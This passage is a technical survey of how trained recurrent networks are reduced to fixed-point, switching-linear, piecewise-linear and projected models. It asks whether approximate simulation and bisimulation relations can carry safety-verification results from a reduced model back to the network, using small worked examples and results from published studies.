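# Approximate bisimulation between trained recurrent networks and reduced dynamical models

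## Trained recurrent networks, reduced models and the question of soundness

A recurrent neural network has an internal state, which it updates at every time step from the previous state and a new input. Engineers use these networks to forecast time series and control machines, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. Training sets the weights but does not show how the network performs its task. Researchers often explain this with a reduced model, a simpler dynamical system meant to describe the trained network. The reduced model might be a few resting states with linear motion around each, or a map made of a few linear pieces.

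Control theory adapted approximate bisimulation from computer science. It is a relation between two systems that keeps their outputs within a fixed distance of each other at all times. If it held between a network and its reduced model, a property proved for the reduced model would also hold, with some margin, for the network.

### The network as a transition system

Write h(t) for the state at time t, a list of numbers, and u(t) for the input. The network is an update rule together with a readout that turns the state into an output:

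h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)),  y(t) = G(h(t)).

In the simplest case, F(h, u) = tanh(Wh + Bu + b), where W and B are weight matrices, b is a vector of biases, and tanh maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. The network in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) has several layers, each with its own hidden state, and uses the ReLU function max(0, x) instead of tanh. Joining all the hidden states into one vector puts this network in the form above.

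Comparing a network with a differently built model requires a format that can describe both. Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately Bisimilar Symbolic Models for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems*, define a transition system by six items: a set of states, a set of labels, the permitted moves between states under each label, a set of observations, a map that assigns an observation to every state, and a set of starting states. A recurrent network fits this definition directly. Its states are the possible values of h, its labels are the inputs, and it has a move from h to h′ under u exactly when h′ = F(h, u). The observation of h is G(h), and the starting states are those the user allows.

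Each state of a network has one successor per input. The format doesn't require this, so it can also describe a reduced model with several possible next states, or a diagram with four boxes and some arrows. The choice of observation matters because a model with three coordinates can't reproduce a thousand-dimensional state, but it might well reproduce the readout.

### Resting states and the boundaries between them

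Hold the input constant. A fixed point is a state h* with F(h*, u) = h*, and a slow point is one that the update leaves almost unchanged. Around a fixed point a small displacement δ evolves, to first order, by multiplication with the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of F:

F(h* + δ, u) ≈ h* + Jδ.

If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian J at a fixed point has absolute value below 1, small displacements die out and the fixed point is stable. If an eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, displacements grow along some direction, and a fixed point with both kinds of eigenvalue is a saddle. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) write the Jacobian of a one-layer network z → Wψ(z) + b as W·diag(ψ′(z)), which is the weights scaled by the slope of the nonlinearity at the current state. The same weights can therefore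 damp a displacement in one part of the state space and amplify it in another.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states such as a closed loop, that nearby trajectories approach. Its basin is the set of starting states from which repeated updates converge to it. The boundary between two basins is called a separatrix. In many systems, it consists of the points that converge to a saddle. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) trace basin boundaries in trained networks by following those points outwards from the saddle.

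Two single-neuron networks with no input show the difference between one basin of attraction and two. In both, the observation is the state x.

Unit A is x → 0.5·tanh(x). Its only fixed point is 0, where the slope of the update is 0.5. Since |tanh(x)| is never larger than |x|, every step at least halves the distance to 0, so the whole line is the basin of attraction of 0. Starting from 1, the state moves to 0.381, 0.182, 0.090 and on towards 0.

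Unit B is the map x → tanh(2x). The equation x = tanh(2x) has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.9575. The slope at a fixed point is 2(1 − x²), which is 2 at the origin and about 0.17 at the other two, so 0 is unstable and the outer pair are stable. The positive and negative numbers form the two basins, and the separatrix between them is the single point 0. A start at 0.01 roughly doubles for a while (0.02, 0.04, 0.08) and reaches 0.951 after nine steps. A start at −0.01 does the same with the sign reversed. Two starts 0.02 apart end up 1.9 apart, which makes Unit B a one-bit memory and also makes it hard to approximate. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) begins with the continuous-time analogue, dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable point between them.

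Large trained networks can have the same kinds of fixed points, but more of them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by input pulses. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. As they increased the size of one pulse from 0 to 1, the network's state passed closer and closer to a saddle and eventually switched to the other memory.

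The hypothesis behind such work, according to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), is that the linearized dynamics around fixed and slow points describe well the mechanisms that trained networks use. A recent review, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), still presents the procedure as the standard way to treat a trained recurrence as a dynamical system. But a list of fixed points does not by itself show where the basins lie. Inputs push the state in arbitrary directions, and Dabholkar and Barak point out that the outcome depends on whether the push crosses the separatrix. One of their test systems rotates at constant speed while its radius settles at either 1 or 3. Its separatrix is the circle of radius 2, which contains no fixed points, so a search for them would not locate it.

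### What a safety check asks

Some outputs may be unacceptable, such as a motor command above a limit or a memory that flips without a pulse. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, state the safety verification problem for transition systems. The reachable set contains every observation that the system can produce from any starting state under any sequence of labels, and the problem is to determine whether this set intersects the set of unsafe observations. For example, let Unit B start between 0.1 and 1, and let the unsafe set be x < 0. The update sends positive numbers to positive numbers, so the unit is safe at all times.

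Nothing this short works for networks in general. Unrolling the recurrence gives a feedforward network with one copy of the update per time step, but Zhang and Xu note that this scales poorly with the number of steps. Methods that over-approximate the network scale better, but their errors can accumulate until the result is inconclusive. Zhang and Xu compute the reachable sets of ReLU networks exactly, step by step, and relax some neurons when necessary to limit the computation.

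Determining which states a recurrent network can reach is also hard in the worst case, whatever method is used. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a fixed ReLU network of width four applied repeatedly to its own output. For any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, they construct such a network that encodes the machine's tape in the digits of its state and carries out the machine's steps as it iterates. Deciding whether some starting state in one given box ever reaches another given box is therefore as hard as deciding whether a program halts, which makes it undecidable when there is no time limit. With a time limit T, the problem is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a row of T tally marks, and NEXP-complete, a much harder class, if T is written in binary. These are worst cases, and a particular trained network may be far easier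 to analyse. Bournez and colleagues leave open the option of avoiding this difficulty by restricting the dynamics or the parameters. A reduced model takes a similar approach by replacing the network with a system simple enough to check.

Analyzing a reduced model in place of a trained recurrent network is useful only if the result also holds for the network. The usual evidence for a reduced model is a low mean squared error between its trajectories and the network's, averaged over many initial states. This doesn't establish that a safety result carries over, because a safety check must cover every initial state, and a single trajectory that the model fails to match is enough to make the result wrong.

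The following example is a small calculation, not a result from the literature. Suppose x → tanh(2x + 0.01) is a reduced model of Unit B. The two updates never differ by more than 0.01 at any x, but the shift moves the separatrix from 0 to about −0.01. Suppose also that the starts range from −0.005 to 1 and that x < −0.5 is unsafe. In the model, the lowest start moves to exactly 0 and then climbs to the upper resting state. Because the update is increasing, all other starts stay above that trajectory, so the model passes the safety check. In Unit B, the start −0.005 roughly doubles at each step, drops below −0.5 at the seventh, and settles at −0.9575. Only starts between −0.005 and 0, half a per cent of the range, become unsafe in Unit B. Averaged over all starts, the settled states of the unit and the model differ by about 0.01, and a test with 100 random starts has a 61 per cent chance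 of including none of the unsafe ones.

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reject mean squared error as a test of reconstructed dynamics for related reasons. In a chaotic system even a perfect model soon drifts from the true trajectory, so the error is large even though the model is correct. Mean squared error also ignores long-run behaviour and can miss the presence of a second attractor. The paper proposes two replacements, one comparing how long trajectories spend in each region of the state space and the other comparing the sets on which trajectories settle, together with their stability. It proves that when a model misses an attractor, both errors grow in proportion to the volume of the missing basin. These measures are better for judging a scientific model, but they are less suitable for a safety check because they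 average over starting points, so a missing attractor with a small basin adds little to the error.

### Exact simulation and bisimulation

Computer science has long had relations that cover every trajectory. Let N be the system of interest and M the model. A relation R between their states is a simulation of N by M if every related pair (q, p) meets two conditions. First, the observations at q and p are equal. Second, for every move of N from q to some q′, M has a move with the same label from p to some p′ such that q′ and p′ are also related. M simulates N if some such R also relates every starting state of N to a starting state of M. A bisimulation is a single relation that meets these requirements in both directions, so that each system can match the other's moves from any related pair, and every starting state of either system is related to a starting state of the other.

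A latch shows "low" until a pulse arrives and "high" from then on. N has four states and starts in a, while M has two and starts in L.

| System | State | Observation | Next state after "wait" | Next state after "pulse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | a | low | b | c |
| N | b | low | b | c |
| N | c | high | d | c |
| N | d | high | d | c |
| M | L | low | L | H |
| M | H | high | H | H |

The relation R pairs a and b with L, and c and d with H. The observations agree in all four pairs. From the pair a and L, a wait moves N to b and leaves M in L, and R relates b to L. A pulse moves N to c and M to H, which are also related. The other three pairs pass the same check, so R is a bisimulation. These eight comparisons, one for each pair and label, cover all sequences of waits and pulses, of any length.

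Suppose we add to M a state X with the observation "fault", which M never leaves, and let M either stay in H or move to X when it waits in H. M still simulates N, because it can match every move of N. The converse fails, since N has no move that matches the jump to X. A check for "fault" on M therefore raises a false alarm about N. Had the check passed, N would have been safe too, because M can produce every sequence of observations that N can. If M instead lacks a behavior of N, so that a pulse leaves it in L, a check that "high" never appears passes on M even though "high" does appear in N.

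For a safety check, the model must therefore match every behaviour of the network. Any extra behaviour in the model can cause false alarms, but if behaviour is missing, passing the check does not show that the network is safe. A model is a sound abstraction for a given kind of property if, whenever it satisfies a property of that kind with a stated margin, the network satisfies the property too. The margin is zero for exact relations. Bisimulation also requires the network to match the model. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) notes that a counterexample in a bisimilar model corresponds to a real one in the original system, so a failed check is informative too.

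Girard and Pappas give a practical reason to use relations between states even when the aim is only to compare observations. For finite systems, testing whether a relation is a simulation takes polynomial time, while comparing the full sets of observation sequences takes much more computation. They also recall that for deterministic systems, which have one start and at most one move per label, relating states gives the same result as comparing sequences. A network run from one known state is deterministic in this sense, but the distinction between simulation and bisimulation matters for a model that allows for its own error by permitting several next states.

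Exact bisimulation requires equal observations, which is too strict when states are real numbers. For example, an exact bisimulation between Unit A, x → 0.5·tanh(x), and its linearization at the origin, x → 0.5x, may relate only equal values, which must stay equal after each step. Since 0.5·tanh(x) = 0.5x only at x = 0, the largest exact bisimulation is the single pair (0, 0). Yet when both systems start at 1, their trajectories differ by 0.119 after one step and 0.068 after two, and the difference continues to shrink toward zero. Good approximations therefore fail the exact standard along with poor ones, and a change in the seventh decimal place of a weight would be enough to break a perfect match. Girard and Pappas call exact relationships "restrictive and not robust" for systems of this sort.

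Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, met the same obstacle when trying to merge neurons in feedforward networks without changing the output. Two neurons in a layer may merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each merged group in the previous layer. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron has incoming weights 1 and 3 from such a group and another has 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the neurons merge. Trained weights rarely match this way, and Prabhakar concludes that for many networks no exact bisimulation merges many neurons. The remedy, as in control theory, is to let the quantities that had to be equal differ by a bounded amount, which leads to the approximate relations.

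With a tolerance, though, the definition alone no longer provides the guarantee. The shifted copy of Unit B was within 0.01 of the original at every step and still ended up on the wrong side. What must one show about a network and its reduced model before the result of a check on the model also applies to the network?

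## How trained networks are reduced to fixed points and linear pieces

Proving something about a network from its reduced model requires a known distance between the two. The methods that produce reduced models come with measures of fit, but most are averages, and some compare the reduced model with data instead of with the network.

### Finding fixed points and linearizing around them

Sussillo and Barak's procedure starts from the trained update F and a constant input u*, often zero. A computer looks for fixed points by minimizing

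q(h) = ½‖F(h, u*) − h‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The function q is zero at a fixed point and small at a slow point. Each search ends at one state, so researchers run many, usually starting from states that the network visited during its task. At every state they accept, they compute the Jacobian J with respect to the state and a matrix K of partial derivatives with respect to the input. Near h* the network approximately follows

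h(t+1) − h* ≈ J(h(t) − h*) + K(u(t) − u*).

The result is a list of points with two matrices each.

Recent work uses the same procedure. For each of two rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts one search from the average activity and five from small random perturbations of it, and accepts a point when ‖F(h) − h‖² is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring dynamics from neural recordings, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. It then compares the true and inferred fixed points qualitatively.

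These tolerances limit the residual, which is the distance a state moves in one update. A small residual doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is close by. For example, the one-neuron network x → tanh(x + 0.000001) has a residual of 0.000001 at x = 0. The square of that is 10⁻¹², so a search that accepts squared residuals below 10⁻¹⁰ would accept 0 as a fixed point. The network's only fixed point is at about 0.0144, and its distance from 0 is about 14,000 times the residual.

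Using the residual to bound the distance from h to a fixed point h* requires a constant κ such that ‖h − h*‖ ≤ κ‖F(h, u*) − h‖ for all h in some neighbourhood of h*. *Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) uses a constant of this kind to bound how far a trained network's fixed point lies from that of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic test case. For a single neuron whose update has slope s at the fixed point, κ is roughly 1/|1 − s|. For Unit B, κ is about 1 at the origin and 1.2 at the two outer points, but it grows without limit as the slope approaches 1.

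There is good evidence that fixed points capture something about how networks solve tasks. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task end up with very different weights but the same topology of fixed points. However, this result compares networks with each other and doesn't measure how far any one network is from its own linearizations.

### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

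A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian J has absolute value exactly 1. If the update is smooth and J is invertible, the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a continuous change of coordinates, with a continuous inverse, turns the network's trajectories near a hyperbolic fixed point into trajectories of the linearization δ → Jδ. A saddle of the linearization is therefore a saddle of the network, with the same number of unstable directions.

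The theorem guarantees agreement only in some neighbourhood, however small, and does not give its size. At the upper resting state of Unit B, 0.9575, the linearization is x → 0.9575 + 0.166(x − 0.9575). Its prediction differs from the true update by about 0.001 at x = 0.9, by 0.12 at x = 0.5, and by 0.80 at x = 0. The linear model also sends every starting value to 0.9575, including the negative values that Unit B sends to −0.9575.

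The theorem also does not bound the distance between trajectories. The maps x → 0.5x and x → 0.9x are equivalent in the theorem's sense because a continuous change of coordinates turns one into the other. But after ten steps from x = 1, the first map reaches about 0.001 and the second about 0.35.

The theorem doesn't apply at a fixed point with an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. For example, the unit x → tanh(x) has slope 1 at the origin, so its linearization there is x → x, which leaves every state where it is. Under the unit's actual dynamics, a state that starts at 1 drifts slowly toward 0 and reaches about 0.12 after 100 steps. The same exception covers networks that store a continuous quantity along a line of fixed points. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo acknowledge this gap in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, but add that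 it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

### A switching linear model trained with the network

A list of linearizations can't be run as a model without a rule for which one applies at a given state. Choosing the one at the nearest fixed point is a guess. Errors also build up when the linear model runs on its own output. For example, the linearization of Unit B at the origin, x → 2x, takes 0.01 to 5.12 in nine steps, while the unit itself levels off below 1.

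Smith and colleagues addressed both problems by training the linear model together with the network. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has its own state a(t). At each step a small two-layer network E, the expansion network, maps that state to an expansion point e = E(a(t)), and the state then moves according to the linearization there:

a(t+1) − e = J(e)(a(t) − e) + K(e)(u(t) − u*).

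The matrices J(e) and K(e) come from the recurrent network's weights, so E contains the only extra parameters. Training minimizes the task errors of the network and of the linear system, plus two penalties. One is the sum of ‖e − F(e, u*)‖² over time, which pushes the expansion points towards fixed or slow points. The other is the sum of ‖a(t) − h(t)‖², which keeps the states of the two systems close.

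In one test, Smith and colleagues used a network of 100 gated recurrent units trained on the three-bit memory task. These units have learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Smith and colleagues calculated the relative error by dividing the distance between the true and approximated states by the length of the true state vector. They then averaged this error over all time steps of held-out trials and over ten training runs.

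The ordinary method's trajectory diverged when its linearizations were run forward for many steps. It was therefore given the network's true state at every step and scored only on its prediction of the next step, using the linearization around the nearest fixed point. This made the comparison unequal, because the switching system had to run through each whole trial without such corrections.

| Task and network | Ordinary linearization, one step at a time | Switching system, whole trial |
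|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory, 100 gated units | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Adding up one of two noisy inputs, 128 plain units | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

The middle column gives reason for caution about the standard picture, because the nearest linearization missed the next state by about 30 to 40 per cent on average, even with the correct state supplied at every step. The switching system does much better, but its score is also an average. If it matched 24 steps of a 25-step trial perfectly and missed the other by 90 per cent, it would score 0.036. On a memory task, that one step could be where a bit flips.

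The improvement on the memory task also came partly from a change in the network. An ordinary gated network has the arrangement that Sussillo and Barak found, with saddles between stable memories. The co-trained network instead had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. Smith and colleagues got the same result when they started co-training from the weights of an ordinary trained network. The accurate linear model therefore describes the co-trained network, not the original. On the second task the fixed points hardly changed, so the better fit there was due less to a change of solution.

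### Networks that consist of linear pieces

Linearization error disappears if the network is piecewise linear to begin with. The almost-linear recurrent network, introduced in 2024, has the update

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Wφ(z(t)) + b,

where φ applies the ReLU function to the last P coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The signs of those P coordinates form a code of P bits, and each code corresponds to a region of the state space. There are at most 2^P regions, so ten rectified units give at most 1,024. Within the region with code σ, the update is exactly z → F_σz + b, where F_σ = A + WD_σ and D_σ is a diagonal matrix that switches the inactive units off.

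Finding fixed points then requires no search. If I − F_σ is invertible, the region's linear map has exactly one fixed point, (I − F_σ)⁻¹b. This is a fixed point of the network if it lies inside the region. Otherwise it is called "virtual", and the network has no fixed point in that region.

The map x → 0.5x − ReLU(x) + 1 is a small example. For x ≤ 0, the update is 0.5x + 1, whose fixed point, 2, is outside the region and therefore virtual. For x > 0, the update is −0.5x + 1, which has a real fixed point at 2/3. A run from −4 passes through −1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 and converges to 2/3.

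Researchers summarize such runs in a transition graph, with a node for each region visited and an arrow for each transition observed. The graph of this run has two nodes, an arrow from the negative region to the positive one, and an arrow from each region to itself. But a run that starts at 3 moves to −0.5, and the graph has no arrow from the positive region to the negative one. A safety check on this graph would miss that behaviour of the network, just as a check on the latch model that stayed "low" after a pulse would miss one. A sound graph requires testing, for every pair of regions, whether any state in the first can move to the second. Each test is a linear program, but with ten rectified units there are about a million pairs.

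Several variants keep the linear pieces but change the units or the update rule. In *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022) made each unit a combination of several linear pieces, which gave better reconstructions with fewer dimensions. In *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the discrete update with the differential equation dz/dt = Az + Wφ(z) + b. Within a region, each coordinate of the solution is generally a constant plus a sum of exponentials, so a computer only has to find when the trajectory first enters another region.

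The continuous-time form also makes closed orbits easier to find. An orbit through r regions in M dimensions satisfies M − 1 + r equations, whose unknowns are the starting point on a boundary (M − 1 coordinates) and the time spent in each region (r values). In a network with 25 dimensions and six rectified units, trained on voltage recordings from a cortical neuron, Brändle and colleagues found two attractors: a closed orbit corresponding to spiking and a stable fixed point.

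In this line of work, the network is a model of some observed system, and the reported errors measure how much the two differ. Brändle and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of states that the network and the observed system visit, and the Hellinger distance between their power spectra. Both are zero when the distributions agree. For systems that are not chaotic, they add the mean absolute error of short forecasts. These measures do not assess the step from the network to its linear pieces, which introduces no error.

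### Removing rectifiers while keeping the fixed points

A thousand regions hardly count as an explanation. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, reduce the number in five steps:

1. Train a parent network of 20 units, ten of them rectified.
2. Run it, record the regions it visits and the transitions between them, and solve for the fixed point in each region.
3. Replace one rectifier with a linear unit. This deletes one bit from every code and merges the regions that differed only in that bit. Reject the replacement if it merges two regions that contain different fixed points.
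4. Continue from every accepted result until all remaining replacements fail the test. For ten rectifiers this took a median of 0.2 seconds and left 476 admissible combinations out of 1,024.
5. Choose among the smallest graphs and retrain the corresponding network from the parent's weights, gradually turning the selected rectifiers into linear units. The parent serves as the teacher, supplying both its states and its region codes.

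A theorem limits how far a network can be reduced. If the fixed points are isolated and lie in the interiors of regions whose matrix I − F_σ is invertible, each region contains at most one. A network with Q fixed points in the regions it visits must then visit at least Q regions and have at least log₂ Q rectifiers. A graph with exactly Q regions is therefore the smallest possible.

Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on four chaotic systems and on memory tasks. Three of the chaotic systems were versions of the Chua circuit, whose attractor has several scrolls, and their reduced graphs reached the limit with 5, 7 and 9 regions. The graph they show for the Dadras system, which has five fixed points, needed a sixth region that contains no fixed point. The success rates below are how often the method produced a minimal network.

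| Test system | Fixed points | Direct training of a small network | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 27 | 29% | 78% |

For the memory tasks, the fixed points are those of an idealized grid with coordinates −1, 0 and 1.

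Starting with a large network clearly helps, but a minimal network isn't necessarily accurate. The retrained networks placed about 99 per cent of the fixed points correctly for the three-scroll system but only 22 per cent for the Dadras system, on which the parent networks also did poorly.

On the memory tasks, the retrained networks had more of the idealized grid's saddles than their parents did, 55 against 37 per cent for two bits and 41 against 28 per cent for three, although their task errors were generally higher. A reduced network with saddles that the parent lacks may be a cleaner solution to the task, but it is a less faithful description of the parent. Tamura and Tanaka also found that retraining can rearrange the transition graph. The theorem establishes that a graph is small, but not how closely the retrained network follows the original.

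### Reduction by projection

Some networks have a small state hidden in a large one. Suppose the recurrent weights have low rank, so that a network without input has the update

x(t+1) = MNᵀ tanh(x(t)) + b,

where M and N have only r columns. After one step the state always has the form Mk + b for some list k of r numbers, and these follow their own update, k(t+1) = Nᵀ tanh(Mk(t) + b). A thousand-unit network of rank 2 is then exactly a two-dimensional system from its second state onwards. The price is a restriction on what the network can be. *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* describes the low-rank constraint as a popular way to gain analytical insight into networks fitted to neural recordings, but cautions that it may limit biological realism.

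*Compressing probabilistic almost-linear recurrent networks without refitting* (Fan and Obst, 2026) studies projection in trained almost-linear networks with noise at the rectifiers. A matrix Q maps the full state z to a smaller one, r = Qz. The reduction is exact if the small state is enough to compute its own next value, every rectifier input, the noise levels and the readout. For the linear part A, this means QA = A_rQ for some smaller matrix A_r, and the other parts have similar equations. Both systems then produce the same output at every step under the same input and noise. If the noise counts as part of the input, the relation that pairs each z with Qz is an exact bisimulation. Fan and Obst built an eight-state example to satisfy these equations, and its four-state reduction reproduced 1,024 random trajectories of 41 steps to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

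Trained networks don't satisfy such equations exactly. To reduce them, Fan and Obst used balanced truncation, which keeps the directions that inputs excite most and that most affect the chosen measurements. They cut ten networks from 64 states to 32 without retraining and tested them on recalling a signal after a delay. Seven of the reduced networks stayed within preset tolerances when the measurements included both the rectifier inputs and the readout, compared with one when they included only the readout. The average forecast error rose from 0.175 to 0.183 with the rectifier inputs included and to 0.258 without them. This difference may arise because a direction with little immediate effect on the readout can still switch a rectifier and change later outputs.

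The better reduction reproduced the full networks' overconfidence on trials with a weak cue, which is evidence that it is faithful. On these trials, the full networks' nominal 90 per cent intervals contained the true value only 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.4 per cent for the reduced networks. However, all the tolerances apply to averages over 600 test episodes per network.

*State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) reduces the state dimension of recurrent equilibrium networks, which are linear systems in a feedback loop with activation functions. Training can guarantee that such a network is contracting, meaning that any two trajectories under the same input approach each other at a geometric rate. A matrix P learned in training certifies this property. Given any matrix V whose independent columns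 span the reduced state space, Shakib sets Wᵀ = (VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP and uses V and W to project the linear part. The reduced network provably has the same certified contraction rate, whatever its dimension.

The result holds even for a reduction to a single state, so it doesn't guarantee that the reduced network is accurate. An iterative algorithm improves V by reducing an error measure for the linear part alone. Shakib leaves to future work how that measure relates to the error in output trajectories. He cites earlier error bounds for a simpler class of continuous-time networks, where it was essential that the reduced model satisfy the same stability conditions as the original.

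### Average and worst-case error

A piecewise-linear version of Unit B shows how average and worst-case error differ. The model replaces tanh(2x) with 2x where 2x lies between −1 and 1, with −1 below that range, and with 1 above it. It has three linear pieces and, like the unit, three fixed points, though its outer two lie at ±1. After one update, the model and the unit differ by an average of 0.09 over states from −1 to 1. The largest difference, 0.24 at x = ±0.5, is the model's one-step error e, which bounds the difference at every state on the line. The average doesn't bound the difference at any particular state unless one also knows how quickly the difference can change between states.

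Attractor statistics are even further from what a proof needs, because they ignore timing. The map x → −x alternates between 1 and −1 whether it starts at 1 or at −1. The two runs visit the same states equally often and have the same power spectrum, yet they are always 2 apart. Ignoring timing suits chaotic systems, but the distribution of visited states is not enough to prove that an output never exceeds a limit.

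A model can also improve on one average measure while getting worse on another. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, fine-tuned almost-linear networks on data from the Lorenz system to raise the probability they assign to held-out data. That probability rose, but their overlap with the true attractor got worse. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories separate, fell well below its true value, so the models became too stable.

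Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, found a similar conflict when they reduced a forecasting system built from almost-linear networks, with about 10,000 parameters, to a rule with two. The rule blends the current state with the nearest point in a supplied stretch of data and that point's successor. Its long-run behaviour depended on the error measure used to fit it. It often just replayed the data in a loop when fitted to one-step predictions, but could produce chaos when fitted to attractor overlap.

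In related work, *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each activation function in a network with linear pieces of known maximum error. The worst-case error of the whole network is at most a weighted sum of the errors at the individual units, and the method keeps that sum below a chosen δ. A bound of this kind would limit the one-step error if applied to the update of a recurrent network.

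*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) works in the opposite direction, approximating a known system f with a neural network. Training reduces the average error and, with a small weight, the largest error among sampled states. Because training covers only sampled states, a verification tool must then prove that the error is at most ε at every state in the domain.

Both guarantees cover a single evaluation of the network. As the shifted copy of Unit B showed, even a worst-case bound on one update doesn't determine what happens over many updates. The last column of the table lists what each reduction still lacks.

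| Reduction | Reported measure | What a proof would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points with linearizations | Residual at each point, qualitative comparison | A rule assigning states to points, and the largest one-step error over a stated set |
| Jacobian switching system | Relative error averaged over steps, held-out trials and ten training runs | The largest error over all states and inputs in a stated set |
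| Transition graph of a piecewise-linear network | Regions and transitions seen in sample runs | Every transition possible from any state in each region |
| Fixed-point-guided reduction | Numbers of visited regions and fixed points, attractor statistics, task accuracy | The largest one-step error between parent and retrained network |
| Low-rank network | None needed, since the smaller system is exact | A check of the smaller system |
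| Balanced truncation | Average forecast errors over test episodes | A bound for every input sequence in a stated set |
| Contraction-preserving projection | Proved contraction rate, average error of the linear part | A bound on the difference between outputs |
| Piecewise-linear abstraction with error δ | Largest error of one evaluation | A bound that holds over all time steps |

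## Approximate simulation and bisimulation, and the properties they carry over

Transferring a proof from a reduced model to a network requires a bound on the difference between their observations that holds at every time step, for every initial state and every input. Girard and Pappas obtained such bounds by relaxing exact simulation so that the two systems still match step by step, but their observations can differ by up to a fixed amount ε.

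### The two definitions

A metric transition system has the six items of an ordinary transition system, plus a distance between states and a distance between observations. For a network, both distances can be the length of the difference between two vectors. There is no distance between labels, so the two systems must receive exactly the same inputs.

Let T₁ and T₂ be two such systems with the same labels and the same kind of observation. A relation R between their states is an ε-approximate simulation of T₁ by T₂ if every pair (q₁, q₂) in R meets two conditions:

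1. The distance between the observations of q₁ and q₂ is at most ε.
2. For every move of T₁ from q₁ to some q₁′, T₂ has a move with the same label from q₂ to some q₂′ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is also in R.

T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε if such an R also pairs every starting state of T₁ with a starting state of T₂.

R is an ε-approximate bisimulation if it meets a third condition as well:

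3. For every move of T₂ from q₂ to some q₂′, T₁ has a move with the same label from q₁ to some q₁′ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is also in R.

The systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if R also pairs every starting state of each system with a starting state of the other. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact relations.

Condition 1 applies only to the current step. Condition 2 keeps the systems in a pair of states in R after each step, so both conditions continue to apply. The requirement on starting states ensures that they apply from the start of each run. Without it, an empty relation would count as a simulation. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2008) proves by induction that for every run of T₁, T₂ has a run with the same labels whose observations stay within ε of those of T₁ at every step.

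Unit A, x → 0.5·tanh(x), and its linearization z → 0.5z show how to check the definition. (The examples with Units A and B are small calculations, not published results.) Let both start anywhere between −1 and 1, observe the state, and let R contain all pairs in that range that are at most ε apart. After one update the distance is

|0.5·tanh(x) − 0.5z| ≤ 0.5·|tanh(x) − x| + 0.5·|x − z| ≤ 0.119 + 0.5ε.

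The new pair is in R if this is at most ε, which holds when ε is at least 0.238. Both updates stay between −1 and 1, every start pairs with itself, and each system has exactly one move, so R is an approximate bisimulation with precision 0.24. Runs from the same start never differ by more than 0.119. A relation containing only the pairs those runs visit would prove this smaller bound, but describing it requires knowing the runs.

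The same attempt fails for Unit B and its shifted copy x → tanh(2x + 0.01). Suppose R contains all pairs at most 0.01 apart. The pair −0.005 and 0.005 moves to about −0.01 and 0.02, which are 0.03 apart and so outside R. Widening R to 0.03 also fails, since pairs at that distance can move 0.07 apart. With starts from −0.005 to 1 in both systems, no relation gives a precision better than about 1.92, because the unit's run from −0.005 settles near −0.96 and every run of the copy settles near 0.96.

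### A hierarchy of distances

Systems with several possible next states can produce the same runs and still fail to match each other transition by transition. Girard's *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* (2013) shows this with three small systems, each with a single label and an initial state with observation 0.

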